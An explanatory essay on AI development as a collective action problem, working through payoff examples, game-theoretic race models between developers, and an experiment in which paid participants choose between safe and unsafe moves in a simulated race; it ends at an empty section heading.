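# Collective action, arms races and public pressure in AI development

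## Why is AI development a collective action problem?

A collective action problem arises when each actor, following its own interest, helps produce a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. In overfishing, the usual textbook example, each crew gains by catching more fish, but when every crew does so, the stock collapses and they all earn less. Many people who build advanced AI describe their industry this way. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, compete for customers and capital. Some of their leaders fear that AI capabilities will outgrow anyone's ability to control them, but say that slowing down alone would only give a rival the lead.

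More than 1,200 employees of these companies signed a statement of that view titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, arguing that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down on its own. They did not ask for a pause. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Not all signatories were convinced that pacing would help. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that it might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panic. The signatures are good evidence that belief in this pressure is common among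 the people who make the decisions, but weaker evidence that the belief is true, since it is also convenient for a company that would rather not slow down.

### Who competes, and what being early is worth

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among models released up to June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic share the top score of 161, and Alibaba has the highest score of the Chinese developers, 153. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of leading models (the numbers that make up a trained model), so others can run them. The field is still open to challengers. In October 2026, Meta launched a new family of models that it says can compete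 at the frontier, as Fried (2026) reported in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*.

For a company, the reward for being early is mostly commercial. Between April and November 2026, weekly requests per active business user to OpenAI's frontier models grew 3.5-fold, while requests to all its models grew 1.4-fold, according to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*. OpenAI studied only its own customers, so the figures show demand for the strongest models but not how much a company gains by releasing them before a rival. Customers also respond unevenly to better models. Across 19 types of department, the correlation between a new model's gains on a test of office tasks and the growth in its use was 0.34.

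Investors have staked a great deal on that appetite. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, Anthropic went public in November 2026 and had a market value of about $1.2 trillion later that month, while OpenAI's last private funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion. Parekh puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $895 billion. The figures for OpenAI are about $70 billion and $750 billion. These are second-hand figures from a newsletter, but even if they are some way off, each company has promised to spend around eleven times its current annualized revenue. Both companies therefore need revenue to keep growing fast, and a long voluntary slowdown would put that growth at risk.

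The companies' home governments want economic growth too, and military strength. China has a policy of military-civil fusion, which brings commercial technology into its armed forces. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly to keep the technology out of Chinese weapons and partly to preserve its own advantage. Since 2025, the Trump administration has also cut domestic regulation to speed up construction and investment.

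### Externalities and the security dilemma

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who makes the decision, such as the smoke from a factory. A developer that releases a model a few months sooner keeps the revenue from those months. If its haste also raises the chance of a disaster, nearly all of that added risk falls on everybody else. A developer that slows down bears all the losses from the delay, while its rivals share in any added safety.

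The economist Mancur Olson analysed this kind of under-provision in 1965. He argued that rational individuals contribute too little to a benefit that a whole group shares, because each of them enjoys it whether or not he contributes. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, draws on Olson and several other theorists to identify five conditions for a coordination failure that is hard to escape: there are several independent actors; each chooses between two courses, one of which harms the others; the harmful course is better for each actor whatever the rest do; all of them would be better off if all refrained; and nobody can easily enforce an agreement. Dasdan also adopts the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that the problem gets worse as the group grows, because each member gets less back from its own restraint while the temptation to take the harmful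 course stays just as strong.

States also face a security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950 for an idea the political scientist Robert Jervis developed in 1978. Measures that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, the second state responds in kind, and both end up less secure. According to Dasdan's summary of Jervis, this spiral can continue even when every state prefers peace, because no higher authority exists to make their promises credible. Export controls on chips fit this pattern, since Washington can regard them as a precaution while Beijing can regard them as a reason to hurry.

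Dasdan concludes that AI development meets all five conditions, and that governing it is harder than governing nuclear weapons was. These conclusions depend largely on the claim that racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. That may well be true of a race for market share, but it is much less certain for a race that might kill the winner, as a small numerical example shows.

### A worked example

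Suppose two developers each choose between restraint and racing. A race is a competition that rewards arriving before the rival, which gives each developer a reason to trade safety for speed. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both choose restraint and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

| First developer | Second developer | First developer's payoff, no risk of disaster | First developer's payoff, 40 percent risk in any race |
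|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 4 | 4 |
| Races | Restrains | 5 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1.2 |
| Restrains | Races | 0 | 0 |

Without any risk of disaster, two developers choosing whether to race or hold back face a prisoner's dilemma. If the second holds back, the first gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If the second races, the first gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The first therefore does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the second, so both race and each gets 2, when each could have had 4 if both had held back. Goodwill or a better understanding of the problem does not help, because each developer still gains by racing. Only changing the payoffs helps, for example through a common rule (a limit that binds every competitor at once) with penalties for breaking it.

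Now suppose that if one or both developers race, there is a 40 percent chance that everyone loses everything, which counts as 0. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth 0.6 × 5 = 3, and racing against a racer is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Mutual restraint is still worth 4. A developer now does better to show restraint if its rival does (4 against 3), but still does better to race if its rival races (1.2 against 0). This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, after the story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable outcomes, because neither developer gains by switching alone.

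A developer's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to restrain. If it puts that probability at *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 1.2(1 − *p*), or 1.2 + 1.8*p*. Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* exceeds 1.2 + 1.8*p*, which happens once *p* is above about 0.55. At 50 percent, the developer still does slightly better by racing (2.1 against 2), but at 60 percent it does better by restraining (2.4 against 2.28).

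The players' beliefs about risk determine whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. With these payoffs, the switch comes at a 20 percent chance of disaster, where racing against a restrained rival is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, the same as mutual restraint. Below 20 percent the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it an assurance game. If two developers disagree about the risk, one optimist is enough to cause a race. Suppose one developer puts the risk at 10 percent. It races, because it values racing against a restrained rival at 4.5. The other puts the risk at 40 percent and would hold back if its rival did, but it knows its rival's estimate and expects it to race, so it races too, even though it thinks racing is reckless. Evidence that raised the first developer's estimate would do more to prevent this race than any promise from the second.

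The example is generous to racing in one respect, because it counts a disaster as no worse than losing the race. If a disaster counts as −10, restraint pays once the rival is more than about 19 percent likely to restrain. But racing remains the best reply to a racer even then, since by assumption the disaster is just as likely with one racer as with two. Anyone who thinks that a second racer adds to the danger should reject that assumption, and the case for holding back alone depends heavily on it. (Researchers have built much fuller mathematical models of such races, with more players and with risks that vary with speed.)

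### Companies and states

The same calculation applies to companies and governments, but the numbers and the remedies differ. A government can impose a common rule on all the competing companies in its country and punish those that break it. States have no such authority above them, so they have to rely on agreements that each side can check for itself, and outsiders cannot easily check a training run inside a guarded data centre.

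A company that falls behind loses customers, while a government may fear that falling behind will leave it open to coercion. If losing the race counts as −3 instead of 0 in the version of the example where disaster counts as −10, restraint is the better choice only when the rival is more than 37.5 percent likely to restrain, up from 19 percent. A government can therefore believe in the same risk as a company and still need about twice as much confidence that its rival will hold back before doing so itself.

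Companies also have the advantage of dealing with each other repeatedly. Game theorists have shown that repeated dealings can sustain cooperation, because each side can punish a breach in the next round. Dasdan objects that this result requires patient players, a game without a known end and actions that everyone can observe, and argues that AI development doesn't meet these conditions. The objection seems right about secret training runs but too strong about product releases, which everyone can see.

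The contest among American developers and the contest with China are also linked. A law that slowed every American developer equally would not put any of them at a disadvantage to the others, but it could still narrow their lead over China, which Amodei puts at six to twelve months in most cases. So an argument against one company's unilateral restraint (slowing down without any promise that rivals will do the same) does not automatically apply to a national law, but anyone arguing for such a law still has to address competition with China.

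### How close the leading American developers are

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are very close on public measures, and their order changes every few weeks. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index. Google was in first place on 28 October 2026 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had passed it with a score of 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on 17 November (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A day later, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth release in seven weeks, which scored 61 and came third (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

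Even Anthropic's lead depends on how much computing effort the user pays for. The blogger thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 drops to 62 and loses its lead at one setting below the maximum.

Epoch AI's index shows much the same pattern. When Lee compared GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, they scored 166 and 164 respectively, with OpenAI ahead in mathematics and Anthropic ahead in software engineering. By late November, the two companies' best public models were level at about 174, according to Parekh. Such scores are a rough guide to practical worth. When Hong (2026) tried these two models on Epoch AI's own tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, neither met the standard the institute expects of its employees.

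OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. But after February 2024 the top model changed 17 times, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Some of these changes may be a company's new model overtaking its own earlier one, because the count is by model.

For decisions about slowing down, it is more useful to measure the lead in time, meaning how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. Amodei wrote in an essay of 30 November 2026 that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He runs one of those companies and was explaining a delay to its next model, so he had some reason to present the race as close. But an insider's estimate may be the best available,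 because the indices compare mostly released models and the developers hold stronger ones in private.

With leads this short, companies understandably fear holding back, since they could lose first place by pausing for two or three months. But companies seem to have been able to survive losing first place so far. No model since GPT-4 has stayed on top for much more than three months, yet investors still value both OpenAI and Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars. The payoff for falling behind therefore does not yet look like the 0 in the example. It could fall towards 0 if AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement, because a lead of a few months might then widen instead of closing. A developer that expects this soon has a much stronger reason to race than the current rankings alone would give it.

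## When do formal models predict racing, and when restraint?

In the worked example, two developers chose once between two options, and the danger was the same whether one of them raced or both did. Real developers can race a little or a lot, watch each other and change course, and their speed may itself add to the danger. Four mathematical models relax these simplifications in different ways. Three of them solve for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. The other predicts which behaviour becomes common when developers imitate whoever is doing well. All four rely on assumptions rather than measurements of AI companies, so they can show which beliefs make racing worthwhile, but not how hard companies are racing today. The models also give different answers about whether it is good for rivals to know each other's progress.

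### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the earliest of the four models. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for every team.

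A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins safely, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. If μ is 2, skill can put one team up to 2 points ahead of another, while dropping every precaution adds only 1 point to a team's score.

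Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the most capable team leads the next by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader with a margin of 0.3 therefore chooses a safety of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. At half that enmity, it can choose 0.6, which lowers the risk to 40 percent.

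Armstrong and colleagues derive formulas for the average risk under three states of knowledge. With μ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster, in percent:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20 | 44 | 45 |
| 5 | 1 | 60 | 67 | 67 |

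The case of complete ignorance shows most simply why extra teams are dangerous. If a team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point, but it bears the added risk only if it wins. With two teams, each wins half the time, so at full enmity the added risk cancels the gain and neither team cuts its safety. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, and every team keeps cutting until its safety falls to 40%.

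Knowledge adds to the danger because a team that knows its position can tell when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. A leader that can also see a rival close behind drops precautions it would otherwise have kept, and close races are common enough to raise the average danger.

Both patterns have exceptions. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill, adding teams can lower the risk, because a weak team is then less likely to win. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. When skill matters little and enmity is low, the risk can be lower if teams know each other's skill. With two teams, and both μ and enmity at 0.5, it is 67 percent if skill is public and 78 percent if it is private.

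Enmity is the input that policy can most easily change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model by having every team promise to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. The winner then keeps less and the losers lose less, which works like lower enmity. Suppose the teams pledge half the prize and regard money that goes to those causes as a loss 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls from 1 to 0.625, and the leader with a margin of 0.3 raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.48.

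These results depend on each team choosing its level of safety once, with no chance to revise it, so no team can slow down to see whether its rival follows, or punish a rival that cuts corners. The model also trades safety one-for-one against speed, so every precaution sets a team back in the race. Where a precaution takes little time, or customers will pay for it, the pressure to drop it is weaker than the table suggests.

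### When cutting corners spreads

Companies sometimes choose a strategy by copying competitors that seem to be doing well, rather than by calculation. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this with evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread by imitation. Developers meet in pairs and race over a number of steps. Each can play SAFE, taking precautions that reduce its payoff and moving at normal speed, or UNSAFE, skipping them and moving *s* times as fast. Each step brings a small benefit, and the first to finish wins a large prize, which is split equally in a tie. A developer that never takes precautions has probability *p* of losing everything it has gained.

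Some developers are always safe, some never are, and conditional ones start safe and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous step.

When the race is short, the final prize is much larger than the other payoffs. Two safe developers each expect half of it. Two unsafe developers also expect half each, *s* times as fast, but each loses it with probability *p*. Both are better off safe when (1 − *p*)*s* is below 1, that is, when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, both are better off safe when the risk of losing the prize is above 33 percent.

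Safe play spreads only when the risk is much higher. Suppose a developer's opponent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe opponent and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one. It also finishes faster, but its winnings are subject to the risk. On average, safe play does better only when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 percent at the same speed. Between 33 and 78 percent, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, unsafe play takes over even though all the developers would do better if all were safe. With five teams in each race, the upper end of the zone rises to 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team that beats all the safe ones.

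The dilemma zone contains both games from the worked example. Up to a risk of 67 percent, the payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma, since a developer does better by cutting corners even against a safe rival. Above that, they make an assurance game, in which a safe developer has no reason to change if its rival is also safe. Unsafe play still spreads at risks up to 78 percent, because a safe developer that misjudges its rival ends up with almost nothing. Turning a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game is therefore not always enough to produce restraint.

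In a long race, the steady income matters more than the distant prize, and the problem can become too much caution. With Han and colleagues' numbers and no monitoring, all developers would earn more by cutting corners as long as the risk is below 50 percent. Yet conditional players have an advantage over unsafe ones once the risk is above 25 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, developers therefore earn less by being careful, and Han and colleagues think policymakers should encourage risk-taking.

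That advice depends on whose losses count. In the model, "social welfare" is the developers' average payoff. A short race with a 30 percent chance of disaster therefore falls into what Han and colleagues call the innovation zone, where they warn that regulation could do harm. Counting only developers' payoffs may be reasonable when a start-up risks its own money, but it is a poor guide when a disaster would also hurt people outside the race. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which an unsafe developer's disaster hurts its rival. In a short race, this does not move the zone's boundaries, because a safe developer beaten by an unsafe one has almost no payoff left to lose.

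The model also assumes that every developer competes with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, ran it on networks in which a few developers have many competitors and most have few. This made unsafe play much rarer and reduced the need for regulation. Almost nothing changed on regular grids, where every developer has the same number of competitors. The uneven networks may describe the wider AI industry quite well, but the original assumption seems closer to the truth at the frontier, where a handful of companies all compete with one another.

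### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, both face a hazard (the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet). A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

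A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. When the firms race side by side, each firm's profit grows at α − β, which is positive because α is larger than β. When they pace, keeping exactly to the threshold, each firm's profit grows at only *g*(α − β), but without risk.

The comparison is simplest if the hazard is a constant, λ, anywhere above the threshold. With a discount rate of *r*, a stream of profit that starts at 1 and grows at a steady rate is worth 1 divided by *r* minus that rate, and a constant hazard acts like an addition to *r*:

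- pacing together is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β));
- racing together is worth 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), whatever the discount rate. Suppose safety advances at half of full speed, so *g* is 0.5, and racing together makes profits grow by 4 percent a year, so α − β is 0.04. Pacing then gives up half of that growth, or 2 percent a year, and is worth at least as much as racing if the hazard it removes, λ, is at least 2 percent a year.

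Racing can still be an equilibrium above that line. A firm that slows down alone does not get the value of joint pacing, because its rival keeps advancing and taking business from it. If a leader at the threshold faces a rival that will race whatever happens, slowing to the speed of safety lets the leader avoid the hazard for as long as it stays ahead, but it gives up (1 − *g*)α of its own growth. The leader therefore prefers to race if λ is at most (1 − *g*)α, which is 5 percent a year when α is 10 percent and β is 6 percent.

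With these numbers, the firms race if the hazard is below 2 percent a year, and no equilibrium of the basic model keeps them at the threshold for good. Between 2 and 5 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would be better off pacing, but if each expects the other to race, both race. In this range, the claim that slowing down alone achieves nothing is true only if the rival believes something similar. Above 5 percent, pacing is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not, because even a leader with a reckless rival would rather slow down for a while.

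A leader's pause works differently under each belief. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader at the threshold slows to the speed at which safety advances, while the follower races to catch up. Both then stay at the threshold. The leader gives up its lead in return for a future without the hazard, and the follower does not use the pause to overtake, because it too would lose everything in a disaster. A leader above the threshold stops completely until the follower or the threshold catches up, though it sometimes races a little further first.

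Fudenberg and Koh also analyze the case where the follower will never stop racing. In their example, a leader that slows until the follower catches up and then resumes racing gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races straight away. Slowing lowers its payoff by only about 1.5 percent, but that is enough for it to keep racing.

Even a high hazard does not lead to restraint if capability is already far above the threshold. Waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth, and the hazard would continue anyway because the dangerous models already exist, so the leader keeps racing. The model is therefore less reassuring for anyone who believes that capabilities are already far ahead of safety.

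Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth by keeping to its speed. If safety advances at three quarters of full speed instead of half, the hazard thresholds in the example fall to 1 and 2.5 percent a year. Faster profit growth from racing makes pacing harder. If racing together made profits grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4, and safety advanced at half speed, pacing would be worthwhile only if the hazard exceeded 20 percent a year (the model would then also need a discount rate above 40 percent). Firms in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also counted losses to others would find it easier to pace.

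### Why hidden capabilities weaken pacing

Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Profit, risk and what each firm knows about its rival all depend on deployed models. The firms can sustain pacing if each keeps to the threshold as long as the other appears to, and races forever once it sees a breach. This threat is credible because neither firm gains by stopping while the other races.

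A firm that secretly goes to full speed builds a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead afterwards. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is in the low region, survives only up to a certain lag in the middle region, and survives at any lag in the high region.

The longest tolerable lag varies a great deal. With the numbers used so far and a discount rate of 10 percent, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a limit of about five months if the hazard is 2.1 percent a year, barely above the lower line, and nearly five years if it is 3 percent. If every rate in the example is ten times as high, so that profits respond much faster to new capabilities, those limits shrink to about two weeks and just under six months. Secrecy is therefore most dangerous when the case for pacing is only just strong enough, or when a short lead earns a lot quickly.

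Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator working inside the company. Doing so shortens the lag without requiring an earlier release.

### The price of one more month

None of these models estimates how much faster competing developers go than they would under a common rule. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate this for a "takeoff period", which runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, devotes another 5 percent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them have at stake.

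Delay is valuable in this model because safety knowledge accumulates with time. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the reduction in cumulative hazard (the sum of monthly hazards over the whole period) from one more month of delay. Without safety learning, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, so competing developers would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. Delay is also useful in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because the threshold moves in the meantime.

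What a racing developer would require in return for a month of delay depends on how the costs compare with the gains. Suppose one of *N* equally placed developers speeds up just enough to arrive a month sooner.

1. Its own part of the development becomes more dangerous. Because it accounts for one *N*th of the industry's hazard, the cumulative hazard that it faces rises by *V*/*N*.
2. It receives its payoff a month earlier, which is worth the monthly discount rate, *r*.
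3. It is more likely to win the commercial prize. This is worth κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where κ measures how strongly the contest rewards an early arrival and π is the prize's share of everything the industry has at stake.

The developer stops speeding up when the cost equals the sum of the two gains. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives *V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π. Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle, because a developer accepts another month of delay only if it is worth at least that much.

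With three developers, Gan sets *r* at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. A month's head start then raises a developer's chance of winning from 33.3 to about 35 percent, which is worth 2.5 percent of its expected stake. Receiving the payoff earlier adds 0.25 percent. Multiplying the total of 2.75 percent by three gives a hurdle of 8.3 percent a month.

Under a common rule, all developers speed up or slow down together, so none gains on the others, and the industry bears the whole hazard that its speed creates. The hurdle is therefore just *r*, or 0.25 percent a month. In the model, three racing developers get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. The common rule that maximizes their joint payoff lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the probability to 6 percent. A developer that adopted the same limit alone would achieve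 much less.

### How much of the gap is due to competition

The racing hurdle differs from the common one for two reasons. Each developer ignores the part of the hazard that falls on the others, and each hopes to take the prize from them. Gan measures how much the contest for the prize matters by removing the two forces one at a time, in each order. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If developers first count all the hazard they create, the probability drops to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap.

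The answer depends on which force is considered first, because the forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger gives every gain from speed, including a better chance of winning the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger. Either force alone leads to far slower development than both together. The average over the two orders is 65 percent, but there is no particular reason to treat that as the true share.

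The inputs are scenario judgments rather than estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that racing developers would put half of their computing power into capability research, as the scenario assumes. Because Gan built the speed of the race into the model, its agreement with the scenario is no evidence that developers behave this way. The 69 months are a result of the calculation, but they require an extreme common rule that cuts capability research from 50 percent of computing power to 0.06 percent. If the rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe falls only to 47 percent.

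The contest explains less of the gap when the estimated danger is lower. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, still about seven times the common one. The contest now accounts for 69 percent of a much smaller gap if removed first and 20 percent if removed second. The fitting method breaks down when the probability is below about 12 percent, because developers would exceed the assumed speed even with no prize to win. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the probability of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent. The surveys did not cover a full-speed takeoff specifically, so the figures are not directly comparable, but Gan's estimates of the contest's share deserve little weight from a reader who thinks the danger is that low.

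The number of developers also matters in this model. Two developers have a hurdle of 5.0 percent a month and take 27.7 months. Four have a hurdle of 10.6 percent, take 14.6 months, and put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows. Each extra developer adds a rival to take the prize from and leaves every developer with a smaller share of the hazard to worry about. Gan's calculation holds the industry's total hazard fixed at any given research share. If each new developer instead adds its own hazard, developers may slow down somewhat as more enter, but the total risk rises in every case Gan calculates, from one developer to five.

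Han and colleagues also find, by a different method, that more competitors make a race more dangerous, as do Armstrong and colleagues outside their special case. Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, so it cannot test this. The finding is therefore one of the sturdier results in this literature. However, mergers and exits would also change prices, capital and the spread of talent, which all of these models leave out.

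### Knowing about rivals and sharing with them

Knowing more about rivals increases the danger in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, but helps restraint in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh. The effect depends on what the players learn and what they can do about it. In the first model, teams learn who is ahead just before making a choice they cannot revise. If the race is close, the leader drops precautions, and no one can reward it later for keeping them. In the second, firms can still respond after learning whether a rival is keeping to the threshold. Each knows that the other will notice a breach, so neither has much to gain from one.

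An evaluator inside a company would produce both kinds of knowledge. A report that a rival's internal model is only a few weeks behind could help two companies that have agreed to pace development detect cheating, but without an agreement it could give them a reason to hurry. This suggests that transparency is safest when paired with an agreement or a rule that it helps enforce. Neither model tests that combination directly.

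Full publication goes further than transparency because it gives rivals the capability itself. Gan considers an ideal case in which every developer publishes its capability findings at once, so all of them work from one shared frontier. No developer can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each developer's research now brings forward everyone's arrival and raises everyone's hazard in the same proportion, so each developer weighs the full danger against the full benefit of speed. The hurdle falls from 8.3 percent a month to 0.25 percent, the same as under a common rule, without anyone having to set a limit.

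This depends on developers publishing everything immediately. Gan notes that a delay gives the publisher a head start, that private research brings the contest back, and that the model doesn't account for published findings also reaching foreign rivals. The catastrophe in the model is an AI that escapes control, so the model leaves out the risk that others might misuse what developers publish. Releasing an AI model's weights, as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai do, falls far short of full and immediate publication, because a developer can release them late and keep its methods private.

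Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives the opposite result for developers that are exactly level and know it. When the margin is zero, the leader takes no safety precautions and disaster is certain. The results differ because a team in Armstrong and colleagues' model can still win by cutting corners, while in Gan's ideal case all the other developers immediately share whatever one gains by hurrying. Whether openness reduces or increases racing therefore depends on whether a developer that takes a shortcut can keep the advantage.

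## Does competition make people and companies less careful?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race much like those in the formal models. The predictions they had registered in advance failed. In a later exploratory analysis, they found that players tended to take risks after their rival had done so, and weaker evidence that players took more risks when they fell behind. Companies are harder to study because researchers can't randomly assign them to compete or not, and competition is rarely the only possible explanation for a hasty launch or a dropped pledge.

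### An experiment with pairs of strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited paid participants online and matched them in anonymous pairs. Each participant played a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in each round, 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

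Only players who won or tied the race risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, the expected payoffs are as follows:

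| How the pair plays | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe (payoff to each) | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe (payoff to each) | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One player chooses Unsafe once, the other never (payoff to the first) | 109 | 103 | 99 |

When the maximum risk is 60 or 90 percent, two players who always choose Safe earn far more than two who always choose Unsafe. But a player who makes one more Unsafe move than their rival takes the whole prize at little risk.

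From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that participants would choose Safe more often at 90 percent. One possible reason they didn't is that the higher maximum greatly reduces the payoff from always playing Unsafe, but takes only 4 units off the reward for a single Unsafe move that the rival doesn't answer.

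The second prediction was about people's general attitude to risk. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. Those who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

In the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, which differs significantly from each of the other groups in a simple comparison. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group only after the earlier results did not fit their model, and its members differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69 percent of it, compared with 23 percent of the group with a maximum of 60 percent. In a regression that controls for nationality, age, sex and choice of gamble, the groups do not differ significantly.

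### What the players seemed to respond to

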